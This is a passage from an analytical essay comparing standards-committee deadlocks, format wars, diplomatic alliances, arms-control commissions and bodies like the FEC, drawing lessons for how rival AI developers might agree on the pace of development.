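The UWB Forum's engineers proposed a common signaling mode, a simple, slow signal that every device would have to support. Devices of both kinds could then recognize each other and share the airwaves, while each used its own design for fast transmission. In March 2004, the committee voted 62 to 54 against a motion to have both proposal teams examine this idea. In 2005, a panel discussed another version, in which the standard would include both designs and a separate project would link them. IEEE 802.15 credits this suggestion to John Barr, one of the main advocates of the UWB Forum's design. By November 2005 the committee had two co-chairs, according to IEEE 802.15's *vancouver tg3a meeting minutes*. One worked for a company in the WiMedia camp, and the other had made the 2004 motion.

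Heile (2006), in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, told the IEEE's standards staff that the process was in "total deadlock". He wrote that one alliance was willing to move forward with a joint proposal, but the other wasn't and had enough votes to block progress. In an email quoted in Sherman's *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal* (2006), he said that one party had "adamantly refused to compromise".

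Heile named neither alliance. The minutes suggest he meant the WiMedia camp, since its opponents kept proposing a shared mode and Roberto Aiello, who had presented the WiMedia design, objected that such a mode would violate the project's terms. The UWB Forum's camp offered a compromise in March 2004, when it was losing and had little to lose by offering one, but it was still doing so in January 2005, when it was ahead. Microwave Journal blames both camps and says neither accepted a design by the company Pulse-LINK that would have supported both kinds of signal.

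On January 19, 2006, 94.7% of voters agreed to disband the committee. The larger IEEE working group then approved the decision unanimously. Heile wrote that the task group had agreed to "duke it out in the market place". The two camps, which had never agreed on a standard, issued a joint statement supporting the decision, according to eWeek.

Both camps could accept this ending because each could pursue its design outside the committee. As early as March 2004, Kubicki's *More Ultrawideband Confusion* described Intel's camp as leaving the deadlocked committee to pursue its own standard. In August 2005, the camp persuaded another standards body, ECMA, to adopt its design. Freescale's chips, meanwhile, were about to go on sale in two products. So neither camp had a strong reason to accept its rival's design. If a body can't stop its members from leaving, it has no way to make deadlock hurt them.

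### What became of the two designs

Freescale and Motorola left the UWB Forum in April 2006, three months after the vote. The WiMedia camp seemed better placed. Its design had become the first published ultrawideband standard, and chips from five companies had worked together in a January test, according to a news release carried by RF Globalnet (2006).

The design still never became common. In 2010, CommLawBlog found little for consumers beyond a wireless microphone, some home video products and a line of wireless USB adapters. The WiMedia Alliance had announced in 2009 that it would hand its specifications to other groups and close. Ultrawideband later returned in phones and car keys, mostly for measuring distance, under a different IEEE standard.

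CommLawBlog blames the failure on the fight between manufacturers. That probably contributed, since the committee spent three years without producing a standard. But Heile also cited significant regulatory hurdles in his letter, and he had said earlier that ultrawideband was still illegal in most of the world. Wi-Fi was also getting faster. A standard in 2003 might have created a larger market, or few people might have wanted the product anyway.

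### Why Wi-Fi reached a joint draft

At the same January 2006 meeting in Hawaii, another IEEE committee unanimously approved a compromise draft for 802.11n, a faster version of Wi-Fi. Its members had also split into rival coalitions, the two largest of which were TGn Sync and WWiSE. Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) describes both outcomes.

The Wi-Fi designs were easier to combine than the ultrawideband ones. The Wi-Fi draft used several antennas at once and made some of the more specialized techniques optional, so a device could follow it without containing two separate radios. The researcher Andreas Molisch told IEEE Spectrum that the ultrawideband proposals were too different to merge, so one had to be chosen, and that a device with both radios would cost too much.

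Leaving the committee was also less attractive for Wi-Fi companies than for the ultrawideband camps. In October 2005, companies led by Intel announced the Enhanced Wireless Consortium, which prepared its own specification. Greg Raleigh, whose company Airgo was outside the consortium, accused it of trying to bypass the IEEE. But the Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies products under the Wi-Fi name, said it wouldn't take part in the consortium's efforts outside the 802.11 committee. A company that left would have risked selling chips without the Wi-Fi label that customers recognized. The ultrawideband camps had no shared label to lose, since each had its own trade association.

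The consortium may also have helped to break up the old camps. It included Intel and Atheros from one coalition and Broadcom from the other, so companies that had opposed each other now wanted the same draft. Bill McFarland of Atheros said the joint committee had made little progress until the consortium appeared, while others complained that the consortium had held up the draft for two months. McFarland and Raleigh both had commercial reasons for their views.

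Raleigh said that all camps would benefit from the IEEE's ban on bloc voting. But the ban doesn't explain why only the Wi-Fi committee agreed, because the ultrawideband committee was also part of the IEEE and its members voted in blocs anyway. A recognized label seems a more plausible cause, although two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. For AI developers, the equivalent might be an audit that most large customers required. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have more influence over Meta if Meta needed the body's approval to sell its models.

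In the 1990s, Hewlett-Packard had enough influence at the IEEE to get a separate working group for its network design, VG-AnyLAN, despite protests at a meeting. The group closed by 1997 because no other company had built the product. Creating separate standards may end an argument within a committee, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will adopt either one.

### How commercial stakes slow a committee

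Two IEEE committees are too few to show whether money generally slows agreement. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied many more decisions at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF requires "rough consensus", and a committee's chair decides when the committee has reached it. Between 1993 and 2001, the share of participants from private companies rose from about half to more than 80%.

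Standards could have slowed because the technology became more complicated. To allow for this, Simcoe compared them with documents that go through the same process but carry no official endorsement. Companies have little reason to block these documents, so their delays should come mostly from ordinary causes, such as technical difficulty or a slow committee chair. Standards took 774 days on average, and the unendorsed documents took 595.

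This gap was wider in committees with more company participants. Each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time needed for a standard, relative to the comparison documents. Company participation rose 30 points during the 1990s, which corresponds to about eight additional months.

The estimate depends on the method. When Simcoe compared documents only within the same committee, it fell to 5.4 days per point. It rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that authors facing strong opposition had given up on official endorsement. For a 30-point difference, these estimates imply a delay of about five months to a year.

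Standards proposed by academic and nonprofit authors took an extra three to six months. Simcoe attributes this delay to these authors having less to trade. A company can offer a patent license or support its rival on another standard, while a professor may be interested in only one standard. Academics might therefore be good at judging a dispute between AI blocs but bad at writing the compromise.

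### The Unix camps

In the late 1980s, computer makers split over Unix, an operating system that AT&T owned. Many companies had licensed and modified it, and a program written for one version often wouldn't run on another. In 1987, AT&T and Sun, a workstation maker, agreed to develop a unified version, and AT&T then arranged to buy part of Sun. Other companies feared that this would give Sun an unfair advantage. In 1988, IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, Apollo and three European companies founded the Open Software Foundation to develop an alternative. AT&T, Sun and their allies responded by forming a rival group, Unix International.

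The two groups had no shared voting rule, so neither had to persuade the other before releasing software. X/Open, a consortium that included companies from both camps, came closest to being a moderator. It published common specifications but couldn't make either camp abandon its own version.

Robert Axelrod and colleagues used this split in 1995 to test a model of how companies choose alliances. In the model, a company prefers a large alliance because a standard with more support is more likely to succeed. But it dislikes sharing an alliance with rivals, especially close ones, because they would gain from the same standard. A division is stable if no company would do better by switching sides alone.

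In an invented example, two general computer makers have sizes of 6 and 5, and two workstation specialists have sizes of 3 and 2. Each company gains the size of any ally of the other kind and loses the size of any ally of its own kind.

| Division | Who would switch? |
|---|---|
| All four together | The general maker of size 5, which gains 5 from the specialists but loses 6 to its larger rival |
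| Both general makers against both specialists | All four, because each is allied only with a close rival |
| 6 and 3 against 5 and 2 | Nobody |
| 6 and 2 against 5 and 3 | Nobody |

In the four remaining divisions, three companies face one, and at least one company always gains by switching camps. So the companies form two camps, each with one company of each kind, even though they all value a large alliance. The model does not determine which of the two stable divisions will occur.

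Axelrod and colleagues applied the model to nine computer companies, which can divide into two camps in 256 ways. They found two stable divisions, one of which placed every company except IBM in the right camp. This is impressive for such a simple model, but it is only one case, and the researchers needed to know the real outcome to choose between the two divisions.

A study of 56K modems supports the assumption about rivalry. Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2005), in *Differentiation in a Standards War*, found that internet providers were less likely to adopt a modem technology when more of their competitors had chosen it, even though the industry expected everyone to settle on a single technology. They suggest that providers' wish to differ from their competitors may have prevented a common standard until a standards body intervened.

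The model is less accurate for AI developers. It would tend to put Anthropic and OpenAI in different camps because they are close competitors, yet they are planning a standards body together. A company may not want its closest rival to benefit from the same technical standard, but it has good reason to want that rival bound by the same safety rule. If it had to leave a rival out of an agreement to slow down, it would choose a distant one.

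The two Unix camps began to reconcile in 1993, when companies from both announced that they would work on a common desktop and common programming interfaces. Microsoft was about to release Windows NT, which would compete for the same business customers. Unix International closed soon afterwards, and Sun joined a reorganized Open Software Foundation in 1994. The camps had duplicated each other's work for about five years, and software companies still had to support several versions of Unix.

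The reconciliation probably had other causes besides Microsoft. AT&T had sold its Unix business to Novell, which removed much of the original grievance. Novell then gave the Unix trademark to X/Open, a neutral body that had been too weak to end the fight but was useful once the companies wanted it to end.

Competition from Windows gave the Unix companies a reason to cooperate so that they could compete better. A strong Chinese competitor might likewise unite the American AI camps behind building faster, which would end the division without producing restraint.

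### Two fights over video discs

Consumer electronics companies fought twice over disc formats, with different results.

| | DVD, 1994–1995 | High-definition discs, 2002–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Main camps | Sony and Philips against Toshiba, Matsushita and Time Warner | Sony, Philips and Matsushita (Blu-ray) against Toshiba and NEC (HD DVD) |
| Rule binding both camps | None that could stop a separate launch | None that could stop a separate launch |
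| Computer industry | Pressed both camps for one format | Split between them |
| How it ended | A joint format before either disc went on sale | Both went on sale, then a major film studio changed sides |
| Main cost | Several months of negotiation | About two years of rival products and many soon-obsolete players |

In 1995, IBM, Apple, Microsoft and other computer companies wanted one disc that could hold both films and software. They formed a technical group and told the two rival camps, one led by Toshiba and the other by Sony and Philips, that they wouldn't support two formats. The camps agreed on a disc that combined most of Toshiba's physical design with Sony and Philips' method of encoding data.

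The computer companies succeeded because both camps wanted their business and the companies cared more about having one format than about which camp won. They didn't need a vote or any legal authority. Customers of AI developers could make the same threat, but it would be credible only if they could do without the models for long enough.

By the time of the high-definition discs, much of the computer industry had taken sides. Microsoft and Intel supported HD DVD, while Apple and Dell supported Blu-ray. The companies that might have repeated IBM's role were now part of the dispute, and talks on a single format failed in 2005.

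*Why are some coalitions more successful than others in setting standards* (M'Chirgui, Chanel and Calcei, 2010) sets out to explain why some companies joined both coalitions. In the ultrawideband dispute, some companies, including Pulse-LINK, also belonged to both camps. Pulse-LINK's good relations with both sides weren't enough to settle the dispute, because it could offer a compromise but had too little influence to make either camp accept it.

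The film studio Warner Bros. had much more influence. It had released films in both high-definition formats, but in January 2008 it announced that it would support only Blu-ray. Large retailers followed, and Toshiba abandoned HD DVD the next month. Warner acted as a balancer, but it ended the contest instead of keeping the sides even. An AI company that supplied both blocs could also end the contest between them, perhaps by giving one a decisive lead.

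### Where AI differs from a format war

Toshiba lost the high-definition disc format war and was selling Blu-ray players by the end of 2009. A format war can be expensive for the loser, but the winner's product doesn't endanger everyone else. If an AI race leads to a catastrophe, the winning company may suffer too.

Deadlock would also have different consequences for AI developers. While the ultrawideband committee argued, the main effect was that people went without a new kind of radio. Heile could reasonably encourage both camps to build chips in the meantime, since experience might lead to a better standard. But if AI developers let the market decide between fast and slow development, they are already racing. They might not learn which safety rule was better either, because a dangerous model can sell well until something goes wrong.

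Simcoe points out that compatibility standards tend to be self-enforcing, but a slowdown would need monitoring even after AI developers agreed to it. These cases are therefore better evidence of how rival companies reach an agreement than of whether they would keep one.

The shared danger might make AI developers more willing to compromise than disc manufacturers were, because no disc manufacturer feared that its rival's format would destroy it. But this applies only to companies that believe in the danger. A bloc that thinks the risk is small would see the dispute as a commercial contest in which it could refuse a compromise and go elsewhere, much as the WiMedia camp seems to have seen its own dispute.

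## Diplomatic cases: alliances with and without a third party

Alliances between states can have higher stakes than format wars. Austria-Hungary, for example, lost the First World War and ceased to exist. Historians still disagree about why some alliances kept the peace and others didn't.

### Europe after 1815

After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia signed an alliance in November 1815 and agreed to meet regularly. In 1818 they admitted France, their former enemy. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, had no charter, voting rule or staff. When a dispute threatened to spread, the governments sent ministers or ambassadors to a conference and looked for terms all five could accept.

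None of the five powers fought another for nearly forty years, until Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea in 1854.

The five powers were less able to decide things together. In 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to put down revolutions in other countries, and Britain rejected the claim. Austrian troops crushed a revolt in Naples the next year anyway, and a French army entered Spain in 1823 over British objections. The regular congresses then stopped. Governments still called conferences on particular problems, and in the 1830s all five powers accepted Belgium's independence and guaranteed its neutrality.

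The camps kept shifting. In the early 1830s Britain and France often stood together against the three eastern monarchies, but in 1840 Britain joined those monarchies against France in a crisis over Egypt and Syria. Governments therefore had a reason not to humiliate an opponent whose help they might need in the next dispute.

The events of the 1820s fit badly with the traditional account of Britain as the balancer among European powers. In that account, Britain could oppose whichever power grew too ambitious because it had a strong navy and no territory to gain on the continent. In the 1820s, its navy could discourage European powers from sending armies to Spanish America, but its small army couldn't keep the French out of Madrid.

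The historian Paul Schroeder argued that Britain and Russia were too strong and too secure for anyone to balance against, and that peace depended on their willingness to respect treaties and each other's interests. If he is right, the Concert of Europe is better evidence that two dominant powers can restrain themselves than that a balancer can restrain them. Historians also disagree about how long the Concert lasted. Some think it collapsed in the 1820s. Others extend it to 1914, but its record is then less impressive because that period includes the Crimean War and the wars of Italian and German unification.

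### How two camps formed before 1914

In 1887, some ties between European powers crossed the lines of the later blocs. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary and Italy but also had a secret treaty with Russia. Britain had agreements with Italy and Austria-Hungary, and its worst colonial disputes were with France and Russia. By 1907, most of the ties across those lines had ended.

| Date | What changed | Result |
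|---|---|---|
| 1879–1882 | Germany allied with Austria-Hungary, and Italy joined them | The Triple Alliance |
| 1890 | Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse | Russia needed another partner |
| 1891–1894 | France and Russia became allies | Two alliances, with Britain in neither |
| 1904 | Britain and France settled their main colonial disputes | Britain moved toward one side |
| 1907 | Britain and Russia settled disputes in Asia | The Triple Entente |

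Until 1904, either alliance could hope to win Britain over or fear that the other would. Germany's growing navy then pushed Britain toward France. From 1906, British and French officers planned how a British army might fight in France. By 1912, the French had concentrated their fleet in the Mediterranean, relying partly on the British to guard their northern coast. Britain could have moved back toward Germany as Russia grew stronger, but many British diplomats feared that Russia would then threaten British interests in Asia again. German leaders could no longer expect Britain to join them and could at best hope it would stay out of a war.

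Britain could still mediate. During the Balkan Wars of 1912–1913, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, chaired a conference of ambassadors in London that helped keep Austria-Hungary and Russia from fighting. The alliances were the same as in 1914. The conference worked largely because Germany held back Austria-Hungary and Russia put pressure on Serbia.

Grey tried again on July 26, 1914, three days after Austria-Hungary had sent Serbia an ultimatum. He proposed that Germany, Italy and France meet with Britain in London. Italy and France agreed, but Germany refused, objecting that the meeting would amount to a court of arbitration over its ally. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28.

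The proposed conference gave each camp two seats and had no tie-breaker. Germany doubted that Italy would support it, and only Austria-Hungary had backed it firmly at the 1906 conference on Morocco. But a different allocation of seats probably wouldn't have helped. Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, and Germany had promised its support in early July. Grey had worked in 1913 with a German government that wanted to restrain Austria-Hungary, but the one he was relying on in 1914 was urging Austria-Hungary to hurry.

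### Commitments that were too weak

The usual lesson of 1914 is that tight alliances turned a local quarrel into a general war. A rival explanation is that weak or uncertain commitments were to blame. Britain had never formally promised to defend France, and its cabinet was still divided at the start of August, so German leaders could gamble that it would stay neutral.

The best evidence for this is the German chancellor's response to a British warning. On July 29 Grey privately told Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador, that Britain might not be able to stand aside if France went to war. When the report reached Berlin that night, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, began urging Austria-Hungary to accept mediation. If the warning had come a week earlier, he might have applied this pressure before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

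But he didn't keep up the pressure for long, and Russia's general mobilization soon gave the German generals an argument for going to war at once. They already expected that Britain might fight, but they thought its army was too small to matter. A firm British promise might also have made France and Russia less cautious, and Grey could hardly have given one without the cabinet's support. Other historians put most of the blame on German leaders' ambitions, which a different pattern of alliances might not have changed.

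Both explanations can be partly right, because they concern different ties. Germany was too closely tied to Austria-Hungary to restrain it. Britain's tie to France was close enough to compromise British neutrality but too vague to deter Germany. The American government risked a position like Britain's among AI companies in 2026, when its officials openly took sides on pacing but no law specified what the government would do to a company that raced.

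The division proved less durable than the war plans assumed. Italy stayed neutral in August 1914 and joined the other side the next year.

### Four powers governing Germany

In 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France each took charge of a zone of defeated Germany. Their four commanders formed the Allied Control Council, which was supposed to decide questions affecting the whole country. The founding agreement, as reproduced by the European history archive CVCE, required the council to decide unanimously and to meet at least every ten days, or whenever any member asked. The chair rotated monthly and had no casting vote.

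If the council adopted nothing, each commander went on governing his own zone. That default suited any power that cared more about controlling its own part of Germany than about influencing the rest. The powers were not yet divided along Cold War lines when France became the first to exploit it. France blocked plans for central German departments that the other three had agreed on without it at the Potsdam conference.

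The council could still decide a good deal. It repealed Nazi laws, dissolved the German army, set up courts, abolished the state of Prussia, and dealt with telephone charges and venereal disease. On February 20, 1948, a month before it broke down, it was still repealing Nazi laws about churches. The four powers could agree when they all wanted to move away from the default in the same direction, as Tsebelis's theory would predict, but they couldn't agree on how to share out coal or what kind of economy and government Germany should have.

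Britain and the United States merged the economies of their occupation zones in Germany in January 1947. In early 1948 they met France in London to discuss a government for western Germany. The State Department's *Coverage and Organization of the Volume* explains that the three were frustrated with Soviet intransigence and unwilling to wait any longer. Soviet officials accused them of breaking the Potsdam agreement.

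### The walkout of March 1948

The council met for the 82nd time on March 20, 1948, at the request of its Soviet chairman, Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky. Three days earlier, the committee that prepared its agenda had found no regular business for it. *The United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary*, a telegram to Washington, describes the meeting. Sokolovsky demanded to know what the other three members had decided in London and what orders they had received. They replied that the conference had produced only recommendations, and the British member accused the Soviet Union of acting alone in its own zone. Sokolovsky then read a prepared statement declaring that the council no longer existed as an organ of government, declared the meeting adjourned and left with his delegation. The other three agreed that he had ended the meeting improperly, but they had nobody to appeal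 to.

The council could have met again after the walkout. Mai (1995), in *Von der geteilten Kontrolle zur kontrollierten Teilung*, follows the next few weeks through Western archives. Soviet officials postponed meetings instead of abolishing them, often giving excuses such as illness, and the council's joint secretariat kept working. Any member could have called a meeting, but none did. The Soviets seemed willing to meet but were too concerned about their prestige to ask. The American commander, General Lucius Clay, became chairman in April and said he would call a meeting only if a colleague formally requested one. He thought the West would never be able to break with the Soviets on better terms. British officials at first urged him to call a meeting, then advised their government to leave the next move to the Soviets. The council did not meet on April 10, the next possible date, and the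 staff sorted files and played tennis and baseball.

In this war of attrition, each side was prepared to lose the council but wanted the other to be blamed for ending it. The Soviet Union had more reason to want the council back because it was, as Mai notes, the Soviets' last means of influencing the western zones. It is unclear whether Moscow had meant to end the council. Time thought the carefully typed statement showed that the Soviets had planned the walkout, but their hesitation afterwards suggests that they hadn't decided what should follow.

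According to *Allied Control Council For Germany*, the Western powers resumed their conference on April 20 and announced a new currency on June 18, and the Soviets then blocked the land routes to Berlin. Neither side started a war. The Western allies supplied the city by air for almost a year, and the Soviets didn't shoot the planes down.

A tie-breaker probably wouldn't have saved the council, because neither superpower would have let a neutral official decide who controlled Germany. But a much smaller shared body survived, in which officers from all four powers coordinated flights around Berlin from the council's old building until the end of 1990. They had to agree on very little, and both blocs wanted to avoid collisions. A channel for reporting AI accidents might similarly outlast a body meant to set the pace of development.

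### Four decades without a direct war

The two blocs that divided Germany lasted until about 1990. The United States and the Soviet Union never openly fought each other in that time, although Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. Millions of people died in wars in which one or both superpowers took part or armed a side. The blocs' membership changed more than people tend to remember. China broke with the Soviet Union around 1960, for example, but neither superpower needed China to defend itself.

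People usually give four explanations for this restraint:

- Two powers could watch each other closely, as Waltz argued.
- Each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons even after suffering an attack.
- Their leaders learned from early crises how to avoid later ones.
- They were lucky.

The Cuban missile crisis is the hardest test of the four. In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. The crisis ended after thirteen days, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

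| Explanation | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Close attention | The Americans found the missiles before all of them were ready | A month earlier, American analysts had judged that the Soviets were unlikely to send them |
| Nuclear deterrence | Both leaders made concessions to avoid a war | Fear of nuclear war hadn't stopped Khrushchev from sending the missiles |
| Learning | The two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 | These lessons came too late to help in 1962 |
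| Luck | Local incidents could have started fighting that neither leader wanted | Both leaders also worked to keep those incidents from spreading |

On October 27 alone, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission, and American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts differ about how close the submarine's captain came to firing it.

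Deterrence best explains why both leaders backed down. The United States had far more nuclear weapons, but Kennedy was still unwilling to risk losing even a few cities. Luck is harder to rule out as an explanation for the four decades of peace. If each of ten crises carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten would still be about 60%, so the peace could have lasted even under a system that was much too dangerous to rely on.

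The superpowers' control over their allies also mattered. The Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev refused, and settled the crisis without consulting Castro. Kennedy likewise bargained away the American missiles in Turkey without telling the Turks.

The Security Council couldn't act against either superpower in the Cuban missile crisis because both had a veto, but U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, served as a mediator. He asked both sides to avoid a confrontation at sea, which gave Khrushchev a way to keep ships back without seeming to obey an American order. The two governments still reached the main bargain through direct contacts.

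### A hotline and a commission without a chair

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line, on which each side wrote in its own language. In the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the Americans used it to explain why their warships were moving, so that the Soviets wouldn't mistake the movement for an attack.

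A hotline needs no chair because either side can send a message without the other's consent. Either side can also lie, so a hotline is most useful when both want to avoid an accident and can check some of what they hear. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China discussed in 2026 has much the same purpose.

The Standing Consultative Commission had the harder job of handling suspected cheating. The two superpowers created it under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles. Two former American commissioners described its work in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy, two secretaries and as many advisers as it liked. The two teams met in Geneva, generally alternating between Soviet and American premises.

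An American complaint moved through roughly these steps:

1. Intelligence agencies noticed something that might break the treaty, usually from satellites or other distant sensors.
2. Officials from all the departments concerned decided whether to raise it and how to do so without revealing their sources.
3. They told the Soviet side in advance what they wanted to discuss.
4. The two teams talked in private. Neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.
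5. The Soviets explained what they were doing or changed it, or the two sides wrote a more precise rule.

The Americans had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance with the 1972 agreements, and the former American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, thought four of them were especially important. The Soviets had raised several questions about American conduct. Graybeal considered only one legitimate, about shelters the Americans had put over their missile silos, though a Soviet commissioner might have disagreed. Graybeal also argued that privacy helped both sides clear up ambiguous cases before outsiders called them violations, but he had an interest in defending his own work.

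One of his four cases concerned a Soviet air-defense radar. The treaty banned testing such radars "in an ABM mode", and the Americans suspected that the Soviets were doing so. In 1978 the two sides agreed on what the phrase meant. For example, a radar didn't break the rule merely because a missile had passed through its field of view. They also agreed to take further doubts back to the Standing Consultative Commission to find a mutually acceptable solution. The *Common Understanding* (1985) added another clarification, on using air-defense radars at test sites.

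The commission couldn't penalize anyone, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The two countries enforced the treaty themselves, since either could respond to cheating by building its own missile defenses or leaving the treaty. The two AI firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain each other in much the same way.

It also helped that the treaty's limits stayed in force when the two commissioners disagreed, so neither side could build during a deadlock, whereas disagreement among AI developers in 2026 left each bloc free to keep building. A similar commission might work well for them after they had agreed on limits, but it couldn't replace that agreement.

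The commission was much less useful against a serious breach. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outward. In 1983 the Americans discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Private talks didn't resolve the matter. In 1988, American negotiators still had instructions to seek its dismantling, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, when relations between the two countries had greatly improved.

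### Neutral states as brokers

A larger set of negotiations shows what neutral states could add. In the early 1970s, 35 states began a conference on security and cooperation in Europe. They included members of both alliances and a loose group of neutral and non-aligned countries, among them Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. Any state could block a decision by objecting.

The neutrals could not force either bloc to compromise. They chaired informal groups, combined rival drafts and proposed wording that neither bloc could easily have accepted from the other. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's postwar borders, while Western governments wanted commitments on human rights and contact between people. The final text, signed in Helsinki in 1975, contained some of each and was easier to sign because it wasn't legally binding.

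Their success varied with relations between the blocs. A follow-up meeting in Belgrade ended in 1978 with almost nothing of substance. At another, in Madrid, the neutrals had just proposed a compromise text when Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. The meeting nearly collapsed, but a revised version of the text became the basis for the agreement in 1983. A neutral with a veto can also cause deadlock. Malta, one of the non-aligned states, then held up the conclusion for weeks because it wanted a separate meeting on Mediterranean security.

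Drafting a compromise between AI developers wouldn't require access to anyone's model, so a university or a small state might do this part of a mediator's work better than an evaluator that depends on the developers.

### Conditions that AI developers lack

Restraint was most reliable where leading powers could control their allies and preferred settling a dispute to fighting over it. Those conditions were present in 1913 and 1962 but missing in July 1914. AI developers could also meet them, although a bloc of equals will find it harder to control its members. The arms-control arrangements also depended on features of nuclear weapons that AI doesn't share.

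Missile silos and large radars are visible from space. The 1972 treaty let each country rely on its own satellites and other remote sensors, and banned deliberate concealment and interference with those sensors, as the nonprofit NTI explains. Neither country had to let inspectors in. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. AI developers would therefore need embedded evaluators or monitored chips, which are more intrusive than anything the commission used.

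A country also needed years to build a nationwide missile defense, so its rival had time to complain, negotiate and respond. The commission met twice a year, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, and that was often enough. An AI developer can train and release a model between two such meetings, and someone who steals a finished model can copy it in far less time than it took to train.

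Finally, both superpowers acquired second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and still destroy the attacker. Neither side could then win with a modest lead in warheads, so each could tolerate some uncertainty about what the other was building. AI developers have no equivalent safeguard. If a small lead can grow into a decisive one, even a few months of undetected cheating might matter, and a company that falls behind cannot regain the advantage. The United States and China still have nuclear weapons, but neither could credibly threaten to use them every time it suspected the other of training a forbidden model.

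## Rules for bodies that contain two hostile camps

Each of the four members of the Allied Control Council had a veto, and nobody had the power to break a tie. Designers of other shared bodies have tried neutral judges, rules that require a majority in each camp, and boards on which public representatives can outvote industry representatives.

| Body | Seats | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
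| US Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Six, no more than three from one party | Four | No investigation, fine or new rule |
| UN Security Council | Five permanent members, ten elected ones | Nine, with no permanent member against | The Council does nothing, and states act as they choose |
| Khrushchev's proposed UN executive, 1960 | One Western, one communist and one neutral official | In effect, all three | The UN's staff do nothing |
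| Montreal Protocol | Every member state | Two-thirds, including a majority of developing and a majority of developed countries | Existing limits on ozone-destroying chemicals stay |
| Northern Ireland Assembly, on disputed questions | 90 (108 until 2017) | A majority that includes most unionists and most nationalists, or 60% that includes 40% of each | Existing law stays |
| Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | Three judges from each country, three from third countries | A majority | The claim stays open, with Iranian money set aside to pay it |
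| Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, Korea | Two states named by each side | More than two, with no tie-breaker | No finding |
| FINRA's board | Ten governors from the industry, a larger number from the public, and the chief executive | A majority | Existing rules and federal law stay |

### The commission without a tie-breaker

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the laws on money in American elections. Garrett (2023) explains in *Federal Election Commission* that most substantive decisions need four votes even when seats are empty, so neither party can act alone. A federal appeals court noted in *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC* that a split vote stops an investigation, so deadlock favors the accused.

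The FEC's deadlock rate depends on what counts as a deadlock. In *Supplemental Responses* to questions from Congress, three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, gave figures for cases the FEC closed between April 2019 and May 2023.

| What counts as a deadlock | Share of the 451 cases discussed in closed session | Share after adding 168 cases settled without a meeting |
|---|---|---|
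| At least one split vote | 64% | 46.7% |
| A split on every vote except the one to close the case | 14% | 10.3% |

The three commissioners preferred the lower figures because members often propose motions they know will fail, to record a position, and because only disputed cases reach a closed session. The commissioners had an interest in making the FEC look less divided, but both points are fair. The FEC's own count for an earlier eight-year period was that 50.6% of the cases discussed in closed session had a split vote, so disagreement seems to have grown. In the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*, a defender of the FEC's design puts ties at typically less than 5% of substantive votes. That figure counts votes instead of cases, and gives a dispute over a late form the same weight as one over a presidential campaign.

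Republicans have called gridlock at the FEC a feature, according to Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023). The argument for it is that neither party can use the FEC to prosecute the other. Gridlock does restrain the parties in this way, but it also lets both break the rules with less risk of penalty.

Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic commissioner, argued in a statement published by the FEC (2022) that a split vote doesn't dismiss a case, since dismissal takes a separate majority vote. This matters because courts had often deferred to the commissioners who blocked a case as if they spoke for the whole FEC. Some Democratic commissioners began refusing to close deadlocked cases, which prolonged the deadlock but let an outside court intervene. The person who had complained could ask a court to rule that the FEC had failed to act, and could sue the accused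 directly if the FEC still did nothing.

### Empty seats

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) stopped working in 2025 because of vacancies, not tied votes. According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026), one Republican commissioner left in January 2025 for a job with the vice president, and weeks later President Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. A second Republican had resigned by the end of April, which left three members, and the last Republican resigned in October. The two remaining Democrats are too few to open an investigation, even when they agree. The backlog of enforcement cases grew from 154 to 307 in a year.

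*Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the cases were approaching a five-year legal time limit by December 2026. If the limit passes before anyone decides a case, the accused wins.

On December 1 a Senate committee voted along party lines to advance two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). If the full Senate confirms them, the FEC will have two members from each party and will need all four votes to act. Any one commissioner could then block a case, whereas blocking one on a full commission takes three.

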